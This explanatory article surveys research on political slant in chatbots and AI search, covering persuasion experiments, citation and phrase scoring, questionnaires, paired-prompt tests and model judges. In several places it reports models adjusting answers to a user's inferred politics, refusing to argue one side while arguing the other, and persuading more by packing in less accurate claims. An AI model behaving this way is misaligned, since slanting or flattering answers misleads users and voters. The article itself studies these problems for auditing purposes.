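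For the third experiment, the team built an imitation of Alexa. Participants picked questions from a list and heard a spoken reply. In one reply, the first group heard that a candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States, while the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group heard the same words with the names swapped, so any difference between the groups must come from which name was attached to which policy.

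| Biased answers heard | VMP | Share who noticed bias |
|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| Four | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Six | 65.8% | 40.7% |

A single answer produced a large shift in opinion, and almost nobody objected, since a listener has nothing to compare one answer with. By the sixth answer, two in five listeners had noticed that the assistant always took the same side. When the second answer favoured the opponent instead, only 5% to 7% noticed the slant, and VMP was still at least 50%.

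Noticing bias also seemed to have a different effect than it did with search results. In the second experiment, people who noticed a biased box had a VMP of 12.5%, against 44.4% for those who didn't. Epstein and colleagues conclude that people who detect bias in a single answer stop trusting it, but their data only partly support this. Among people who heard four biased answers, those who noticed the bias were much less affected than those who didn't, but among people who heard six, the two groups hardly differed.

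These experiments support the idea that slant can shift opinion without a ranking. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary use, because participants were choosing between two strangers based on a few sentences, some of them invented.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

Experiments with real language models have since become much larger and better controlled, but most study models that researchers instructed to argue for one side.

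*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports preregistered experiments conducted during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

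Points on such a scale measure how strongly people prefer a candidate, while VMP counts changed votes, so the two are not comparable. The American figures still look modest beside a VMP of 40% or 60%. By 2024 nearly every American voter had an opinion of Trump, while most of the participants in Epstein's experiments had never heard of Tony Abbott. Even so, 3.9 points is several times the effect researchers have typically measured for television advertisements in presidential campaigns.

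In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants to find out what makes a model persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, had a smaller effect. The most persuasive models packed the most factual claims into the conversation, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

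Lin and colleagues likewise found that their models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and that models not allowed to use facts were much less persuasive. Both findings fit the exposure explanation from the search experiments. People seem to respond to how much material they see on one side. A chatbot can supply that material faster than a page of links, and a user who asks follow-up questions will get even more.

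### Chatbots that merely lean

A company that releases a slightly slanted chatbot has usually not told it to persuade anyone. The persuasion experiments therefore give something like an upper limit for current products, and the more relevant question is how a slanted model affects opinion when it has not been told to persuade.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested whether a slanted chatbot can move opinion. About 300 Democrats and Republicans talked with a version of ChatGPT that had hidden instructions to answer as a radical left-wing partisan, as a radical right-wing partisan, or neutrally. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between services such as welfare and public safety. In both tasks, people who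 talked with a partisan version moved towards its side, even when it leaned against their own party. People who knew more about AI may have been slightly less affected.

The models in this experiment were not instructed to persuade, but a "radical" slant is much more extreme than what audits find in commercial chatbots. The experiment also used topics on which few people have a settled view, and influence seems to be greatest on such topics, judging from the search experiments.

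Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) used models much as companies had released them, without asking them to favour anyone. In *Hidden Persuaders*, 935 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Separate tests showed that the models leaned towards the Democratic nominee. During the conversations, the Democrat's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

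This is the most direct evidence that an ordinary lean can matter, but it is fairly weak. People's opinions may change during a conversation for several reasons, including simply spending a few minutes thinking about the candidates. The experiment did not compare each model with an otherwise identical one that had no lean. All three models are now several generations old, and companies have since worked on making their chatbots more even-handed.

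Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with internet search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK, both increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones by similar amounts, across several models and kinds of instructions. A chatbot can still give people a one-sided selection of true statements, so the result is reassuring about accuracy but provides little evidence about slant.

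The same researchers estimated from a public survey that 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. Potter and colleagues recorded a 3.9-point change in the margin. If a slanted chatbot moved the margin among those UK voters by the same amount, the national margin would move by 0.13 × 3.9, or about half a point, according to a rough calculation similar to Epstein and Robertson's formula. This estimate combines data from two countries and assumes that the whole change was due to slant and lasted until polling day, so it is probably too high for a slight slant in 2024. But far more people use chatbots now, and half a point is more than the 0.24% margin that Epstein and Robertson give for the 2010 Australian election.

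## Which search-audit measures still work on chatbot answers?

If people are swayed by the balance of what they read, auditors need to measure that balance in a chatbot's answers. Some search-audit measures still work because a chatbot's answer, like a results page, can link to websites, name politicians and issues, and use phrases that one party prefers. Auditors can count these links, names and phrases without judging what the answer argues.

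### Scoring the links in an answer

When a chatbot searches the web and cites its sources, an auditor can look up each source's domain score and average the scores, as with a page of search results. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used domain scores to classify the news outlets cited in conversations from March to May 2025, in which real users compared answers from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. Outlets scoring below −0.33 counted as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of the news citations from Google's models, 23.6% from Perplexity's and 14.5% from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received no more than 1.2% from any of the three.

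Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. Right-leaning outlets were almost absent, but "left-leaning" is an odd label for some of the outlets that received it. Among the 20 news sites that OpenAI's models cited most, the left-leaning ones were El País, Le Monde, the Atlantic, the Russian news site RBC and Know Your Meme, a site about internet jokes. The scores are based on which Americans shared each site on Twitter, so foreign outlets may score as left-leaning because Democrats share more foreign news. Most of the questions weren't about politics, and only 9% of all the citations went to news sites.

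The measured lean also depends on the baseline. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared ordinary Google results with the sources cited in AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that Google places above them. In data from 2024 and 2025, the summaries cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. This is compatible with Yang's finding, because a summary's sources can lean left overall but less so than the links below it. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to ordinary Google and Bing, and the average source leaned left on all eight. Some of the lean in chatbots' citations therefore probably comes from the search engines or the web itself.

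Aral and colleagues could rate only about a fifth of the domains using the website Media Bias/Fact Check. From these ratings, they concluded that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sources than ordinary search does. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found the opposite in March and April 2026, with different queries and a finer-grained credibility score. Google may have improved its sources since then, or the two rating systems may disagree about the same websites. A finding about political lean that relies on one set of ratings might also not hold with another.

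Many chatbot answers have no links to score. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) also found that Gemini models seldom gave links. An average link score from the answers that do include links may not represent the whole product.

Other links go to sites whose score means little. According to Renascence, AlgorithmWatch ran 4,480 election-related Google searches and found that AI Overviews cited YouTube disproportionately. A score for youtube.com doesn't measure the politics of a particular video. In *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), a study of Japan's 2026 election, press outlets accounted for only 46% to 61% of the citations by four AI search engines. The engines also often used sources that candidates or parties could easily publish or edit.

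Outside the United States, auditors need different scores. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) used a national survey of news audiences in Iceland to study which outlets an AI system cited when it searched the web. The audiences of the cited outlets leaned right of the population, though the researchers call this analysis exploratory. The system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers, and attributed this partly to unclear rules between news organisations and AI companies. An auditor who saw only the citations could mistake a source that the chatbot can't use for one that it could have cited but didn't.

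### Separating the model from the search engine

A search tool returns pages to the model, which cites some of them. To measure how much slant the model's selection adds, auditors can subtract the average slant score of the pages it received from the average score of those it cited. Kulshrestha and colleagues used the same approach to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the slant of the available tweets.

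Outsiders usually see only the sources a chatbot cites, not everything the model received. They also can't use an ordinary results page to infer what it received. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

Hagar avoided this problem by supplying the search results. In an experiment with a framework called TRACE, six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from publishers that AllSides rated as left-leaning, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models saw each article's title, web address and first 40 words, and could open the full text.

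Each model answered every question ten times without any memory of the user and ten times with each of nine short memories, for a total of 3,000 trials. Hagar shuffled the order of the articles between repetitions, but compared each answer with a no-memory answer based on the same order. The measure of partisan balance covered the first three articles cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles cited, up to three

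Without a memory, all six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 means that the first three articles included roughly one more left-leaning article than right-leaning. The lean can't come from the search tool, which returned equal numbers of articles from each side.

The table shows how the memories changed the citations, averaged over the six models. The asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

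| Memory about the user | What Hagar measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points |
| Likes a named centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points |
| Is a Republican | Balance of first three citations | +0.125 |
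| Is a Democrat | Balance of first three citations | −0.035* |
| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | Balance of first three citations | +0.123 |
| Same as above | False or conspiracy article cited anywhere | +6.3 points |

A change of 0.125 is like replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The Democratic memory may have had less effect because the citations already leaned left. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect. The user's occupation had none either, although Hagar chose college professor and real estate broker, two jobs that correlate strongly with party.

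The increase in citations of false or conspiracy articles came mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited them in 24% of answers without a memory and in 54% when the user distrusted the media. OpenAI's three models never cited them. A model can cite an article to reject it, so these figures don't show how often the models endorsed a false claim.

The models' leftward lean without a memory may not be entirely political. For three of the five questions, Hagar found too few right-leaning articles among those that real chatbots had cited, and had to look elsewhere for more. If the added articles were less relevant, even a model that ignored politics would have cited them less often. The evidence for the memories' effects is stronger, because the models chose from the same articles with and without a memory. Those effects may still differ in a commercial product, where a memory could also change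 what the model searches for.

### Counting names and issues

Counting how often an answer mentions each party doesn't require links, so this measure also works on a chatbot that answers from its training alone. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* used it in the week before each of the 2024 elections for the European Parliament and the US presidency. The researchers sent neutral queries to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 US counties. They put similar but more conversational questions to Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and to ChatGPT, which in this test could not.

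GPT-4o identified the politicians, parties and issues, and people checked the output. The researchers used opinion polls, the previous election's results and each political group's share of media coverage to decide how often that group should appear.

In Europe, the radical right's share of political mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than its polling or past results would predict, but not more than the media did. Whether ChatGPT overrepresented the radical right therefore depends on whether a chatbot should reflect voters or the press. ChatGPT also mentioned Green parties more than most of these baselines would predict.

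In the United States, Google mentioned the two parties about equally often, so the researchers also compared issues. On Google, 83% of the results about issues concerned topics that mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which is important to almost everyone, lowered this to 62%, so the result depends heavily on how researchers assign issues to parties. ChatGPT's choice of issues was closer to the public's overall priorities. Copilot's resembled Bing's, which is consistent with a chatbot with web search taking on some of the search engine's emphasis.

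The evidence on chatbots is thin, with only 205 answers in the sample, compared with more than 4,300 pages of search results. The researchers counted names in the full text of chatbot answers but only in the headlines and web addresses of search results, so the raw frequencies aren't comparable. They also left out questions the chatbots refused to answer, and refusal rates varied considerably between countries.

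A bigger problem is that the count ignores tone. A headline warning voters about a radical-right party counts the same as one praising it. The researchers reply that visibility can influence votes whatever the tone, which may well be true for a small party that few voters know. But a chatbot that mentioned Donald Trump ten times to criticise him would seem, by this measure, to favour Republicans.

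### Counting partisan phrases

Word choice can reveal some of what names and links miss. Hu and colleagues collected speeches and letters by 20 Democratic and 19 Republican politicians from 2008 to 2018, then scored words and two-word phrases with a formula like the one for domain scores. If *r* is a phrase's frequency in the Republican texts and *d* its frequency in the Democratic ones, then

phrase score = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

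"Climate crisis" scored −0.91 and "gun safety" −0.85, while "illegal immigrant" scored 0.86 and "death tax" 0.98. A text's score is the average score of its strongly partisan phrases. Before scoring a text, the researchers removed any words that appeared in the search query, because a page about the "death tax" will naturally use that phrase.

In October 2018, researchers compared the snippets under Google's links with the pages the snippets came from. They could score only 17% to 33% of the pairs, because in the rest either the snippet or the page contained no strongly partisan phrases. Of the snippets they scored, 54% to 58% were more partisan than their page, and 19% to 24% leaned the other way. The ranges reflect how strictly the researchers defined "strongly partisan".

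Hu and colleagues thought it very unlikely that Google had deliberately made snippets more partisan than their pages. Its software tended to take snippets from the top of a page, where journalists often put partisan quotations. Part of the effect may also come from averaging fewer phrases, because a typical snippet contained only one or two partisan phrases and a typical page between 30 and 52. Suppose a page has 18 phrases that score 0.8 and 12 that score −0.8, for an average of 0.16. A snippet with one of these phrases, picked at random, would be more partisan than the page in the same direction 60% of the time and lean the other way 40% of the time. Auditors who use phrase scores on chatbots should therefore compare answers of similar length.

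The method can score any text, but it would need a new list of phrases because political language has changed since 2018. It also ignores negation and sarcasm. An answer explaining why economists object to the term "death tax" would score as Republican if the user hadn't used the term first.

Chatbots may also avoid such phrases. Hu and colleagues suggested that search engines could make snippets less partisan by writing summaries in new words instead of copying sentences. AI products now do this, and *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries by web browsers with built-in AI reduce the political bias of news. But a model could replace every loaded phrase with a neutral one and leave a one-sided argument intact, and a phrase score would measure only the change in wording.

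### A one-sided answer that scores zero

A chatbot answer can cite good sources and still misrepresent them. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews and found that the cited pages did not properly support 11% of them. The credibility of a source was almost unrelated to how well it supported the claims.

An answer can also be one-sided when every claim is accurate. Suppose a user asks whether a state should raise its minimum wage to $18, and a chatbot gives this invented answer, with its sources in parentheses:

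> Democrats in the legislature support the increase and Republicans oppose it. It would raise pay for about 200,000 people (a left-leaning newspaper). The state budget office expects some employers to cut hours (the budget office), and several restaurant owners say they would close (a right-leaning newspaper). Other states are trying similar increases, so waiting a year would show whether the risk is worth taking.

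The answer cites one source from each side and a neutral one, so its balance on Hagar's measure is 0. It mentions each party once. Apart from the words in the question, it has no phrase obviously associated with either party. But it gives one benefit and two drawbacks, then recommends a delay, which opponents of the increase would want.

If the last sentence instead said that waiting a year would cost those 200,000 people a year of higher pay, the answer would lean the other way, but its scores for links, party mentions and partisan phrases would stay the same. An auditor has to judge the argument itself to tell the two versions apart.

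## How can slant in free text be scored?

A text can lean in several ways at once, and an auditor has to decide which of them to score. Suppose a user asks whether a city should cap rent increases, and two chatbots give these invented answers:

> A cap would protect families from sudden increases that push them out of their neighbourhoods. In cities with caps, tenants stay in their homes longer. Landlords complain that a cap would cut their profits.

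> A cap would let politicians set prices. In cities with caps, some landlords sell or convert their flats, which leaves fewer to rent. Tenant groups insist that renters need help.

Suppose too that every factual claim here is true. Neither answer states a position, but the first clearly favours the cap and the second opposes it. They choose different arguments, and each omits the best fact on the other side. The first frames the policy as protection, and the second frames it as political control. The tone of each is also unfriendly to one side, since landlords "complain" in the first and tenant groups "insist" in the second.

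A chatbot can also show slant by refusing requests to argue one side more often than the other. A single answer can't reveal this, so an auditor would have to ask many times for a speech supporting the cap and a speech opposing it, then compare how often the chatbot declines each.

Even the order of two clauses can slant an answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received but contained controversial claims. The speech sounds better if the clauses are reversed. Each such choice is defensible by itself, so the slant may show up only across many answers.

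Researchers categorize forms of slant differently. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), scorers look for four: treating one position as the only defensible one, loaded framing, leaving out one side's arguments, and moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. OpenAI lists five, two of which concern how the chatbot treats the user. Two audits that each report a "bias score" may therefore have counted different things.

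### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a political questionnaire, instead of scoring free text, and place the model on a scale according to its answers. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Its four answer options range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

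*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this format affected the models of the time. The study gave ten models the statements and the four options without ordering them to choose. Every model often failed to pick an option, and four never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier studies had added an instruction to choose, which turns a two-sided answer into a one-sided one.

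The team then asked GPT-3.5 and a small model from the French company Mistral to write opinion pieces and similar texts about the same statements. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the quiz but mostly disagreed in prose. They never switched in the other direction, so part of the change may come from a general tendency to disagree in prose. Rewording the prompt to ask for a model's "perspective" on a statement, or how it "perceives" the statement, could also shift the model's position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

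Newer models still lean left on questionnaires. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports this for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three sets of questions, although the answers also depend on who seems to be asking. The result is repeatable, but it is much less clear what it predicts.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to compare their views with those of candidates, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing SVP.

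Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time in the main version of the test. The other eight agreed most with centrist parties. On Smartvote they had been 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist Die Mitte, but on the referendums they were 22 points closer to Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

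One explanation is caution. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree more with parties further right, whatever its political slant. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral's model voted no on 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

However, the title's contrast between principle and practice is too simple, because Smartvote also includes concrete proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Some models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes, and if centrist parties usually win, a model that has memorized the outcomes will look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the public on votes held after a model's release, but he had few such votes to check. Both tests also made the models choose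 from a short list, so neither shows what the models would have written in their own words.

Two questionnaires can also give conflicting results for the same model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a version of Grok that had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test but was classed as an "establishment liberal" by a Pew Research Center quiz. In Denmark, a questionnaire for election candidates placed every model in the centre or left of it. When the researchers asked chatbots which party fictitious voters should choose, the three parties recommended too often included the right-wing Liberal Alliance, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. A voter who wants advice would learn more from the test of recommendations than from the questionnaire.

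### Slanted prompts

OpenAI designed its evaluation of October 2025 to resemble real conversations more closely. It covers 100 topics with about 500 prompts, writing each topic's question in five versions: emotionally charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
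- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias when prompts were neutral or mildly slanted, and a moderate amount when they were charged. Charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. When the model was biased, it most often presented opinions as its own, gave one-sided coverage or amplified the user's slant.

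The comparison between liberal and conservative prompts is hard to interpret because the prompts differ in more than their slant. On immigration, the mildly liberal prompt asks why conservatives oppose immigrants at the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. A gap between their scores could come from the difference between describing other people's motives and listing drawbacks. Brookings also criticises OpenAI for giving outsiders no way to reproduce the test.

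OpenAI applied the same scoring to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most people ask about other things, so the rate should be calculated as a share of political responses. If 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI says the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are. Scoring answers one at a time would also miss a slant too slight to count as bias in any single answer.

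An alternative is to use a very large number of neutrally worded requests. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took thousands of writing requests from real conversations and replaced the subject of each with 212 political issues in turn. It rated the texts the models wrote on a five-point scale from only favourable to only unfavourable. Each of the eight models tested in November 2024 took a single stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues, though that stance was often neutral. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. Those models are now old, but the method is a good way to find a model's default position without asking for one.

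### Paired prompts

Anthropic tested whether a chatbot helps both sides equally well by using paired prompts that covered 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each pair of answers for even-handedness and recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the chatbot had refused.

The leading models scored around 95% for even-handedness, but GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their companies' system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed, but this can't fully explain the ranking, since Gemini came first without a system prompt.

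The other two measures are less useful for detecting slant, because Anthropic published them as overall rates and an auditor needs the difference between the two sides. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of requests. That refusal rate could mean that it refused 5% of requests from each side, or 10% from one side and none from the other.

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, designed a stricter test. They paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked a model to argue for and against each. A model judge then compared the two texts for 38 techniques that might favour a side, including selective caveats and uneven scepticism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a religion, offering instead to criticise particular laws and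 movements.

On their scale, where 100% means no detected difference in rhetoric, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. These scores are far below Anthropic's, but the two scales have different standards for what counts as a difference. Anthropic notes that almost any model would fail if the test covered enough details.

The scores also don't show which side a model favors. A model that was harsher on Reagan in half of the pairs and harsher on Obama in the other half would be inconsistent without leaning either way. The team's second measure, "helpfulness consistency", is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that is fully helpful to the left and half as helpful to the right would score 75%, the same as one that is 75% helpful to both sides.

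Any paired test also relies on the pairs being fair. Obama and Reagan did different things, so an accurate critic would not treat them identically. Asking for arguments for and against the same policy avoids some of this problem, though one side may still have more evidence to cite.

### Asking readers

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked members of the public to score slant. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

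Democrats agreed with Republicans that the chatbots were slanted. This matters because if only Republicans had seen a slant, the ratings might have reflected their politics more than the chatbots' answers. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second strongest, although Elon Musk had promised an unbiased chatbot.

In one answer from the study, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should end because it allows no second chances, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers could recognise the answer as left-leaning without checking any facts or knowing a term for the omission.

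People may be better at sensing that an answer is slanted than at saying exactly what is wrong with it. Stray and colleagues asked participants separately whether they approved of an answer and whether it was biased, was fair, was a good summary and included their own view. The ratings all correlated strongly. People seem to form one overall impression of an answer, so a survey can establish that they perceive a slant but probably can't show whether it comes from omission or tone.

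Perceived slant can differ from actual slant. Hall accepts that an accurate answer may not seem neutral, and that some facts and principles should outweigh readers' impressions. Large surveys are also expensive, so companies can't run one for every update.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published a test of six chatbots. It sorted their answers to political questions by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The results made OpenAI's model look extremely one-sided. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the full breakdown for four companies, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* names the models.

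| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. If that answer is 3% of the total, the newspaper scored about 30 answers per model, which fits all the percentages in the table. The difference between Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% would then be a single answer, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to dismiss this way.

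According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the newspaper queried the models through their APIs, the connections that programmers use, without personalization and with a limit of 30 words per answer. The limit could greatly affect the results. Suppose a model picks its arguments at random, and 80% of the arguments it might use lean left. If each answer has room for one argument, 80% of answers will be exclusively left-leaning. If each has room for six, only 26% will be, and nearly all the rest will include both sides, even though the model's lean is the same.

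Gemini's answers showed that thirty words are enough for an argument on each side, and every model had the same limit. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 was much more likely than Gemini to give only one side when it had to be brief. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, where answers are usually longer and OpenAI adds its own instructions to the model.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the result. It may have got a different result because it tested longer answers or the full product. Without details of its attempt, the company's statement doesn't show that the newspaper made a mistake.

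Other tests only partly support the newspaper's ranking. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who tested older versions with a different method, also found the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's. But in the test by Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same. Gemini apparently avoids taking a side when someone asks a question, which would also explain why it refused to vote in Barmettler's referendums. When a user asks it to argue for one side, its rhetoric seems about as uneven as GPT-5.5's.

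The contrast is sharper for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative. Brookings found it the most conservative of seven chatbots on the Political Compass Test. In the *Post*'s test, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. Or its training may have worked better for choosing conservative quiz answers than for making conservative arguments.

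### Can one model judge another?

Reading thousands of answers takes people too long, so most of these tests use a language model to judge them. Its accuracy depends heavily on the task. In the 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4 almost always matched the researchers when it classified texts as agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. The five-point scale in *IssueBench* was harder. The best judge rarely confused favourable answers with unfavourable ones, but it scored 0.77 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Its score rose to 0.88 when the researchers stopped distinguishing "only" from "mostly" favourable or unfavourable.

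People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three models rate the stance of the same 200 answers. On average, two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.77, and two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.79.

An auditor who shows people a judge's verdicts and reports only how often they accept them can easily overestimate how well the judge agrees with people. In an earlier study that *Poli-Bias* (2026) used to develop its judge, 20 people looked at a model's scores and marked whether they agreed. On the 132 scores they corrected, two newer judges' agreement with people was only 0.33 and 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures probably understate the judges' overall agreement, since the corrected scores were presumably among the hardest.

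AI judges from different developers often agree. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Part of this agreement is due to chance, because most pairs passed. If two judges each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree 82% of the time.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges, Claude and GPT-5, differed most in their even-handedness scores for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one politely called the issue complex without doing the task, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive text. Claude failed such pairs. Both judges had the same written instructions, so they must have weighed them differently.

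Judges can give consistent scores and still be wrong, especially if they share a political leaning. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. A judge that made the same errors would find a left-wing slant in a neutral chatbot and miss an extreme right-wing slant. Judging a chatbot's answer is a different task from classifying news, but these errors show why a judge needs to be tested on material from both sides.

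*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* tried to reduce the risk by choosing judges partly for their differing politics, and Timoneda used judges from two developers and checked them against human coding. But a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes, and most models lean the same way on questionnaires.

An auditor can also easily check the judge by giving it mirror-image texts, like the two answers about rent at the start of this section. A fair judge should score them as equally slanted in opposite directions. If it scores one as biased and the other as balanced, the auditor has measured part of the judge's own slant. A judge that places every text slightly too far left can still rank chatbots correctly, but its scores can't be used to tell which one is neutral.

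### Should every answer be balanced?

One of the *Post*'s questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. According to The Decoder, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. This made Gemini more balanced under the newspaper's scoring, but it may not have made the answer better.

The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding a conservative argument would mean treating facts and basic rights as opinions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) similarly argues that giving all opinions equal opportunities could violate constitutions or human rights, citing defenses of Nazism as an example. *IssueBench* includes 25 issues related to crime or hateful ideology,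 such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which most people would want a chatbot to take a consistent stance.

The case for balance is strongest on questions about values, and Stray and colleagues limited their study to these. Much of the *Post*'s test covered similar questions, including the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance. Stray and colleagues also argue that one source trusted by both sides is better for society than rival sources each trusted by only one side.

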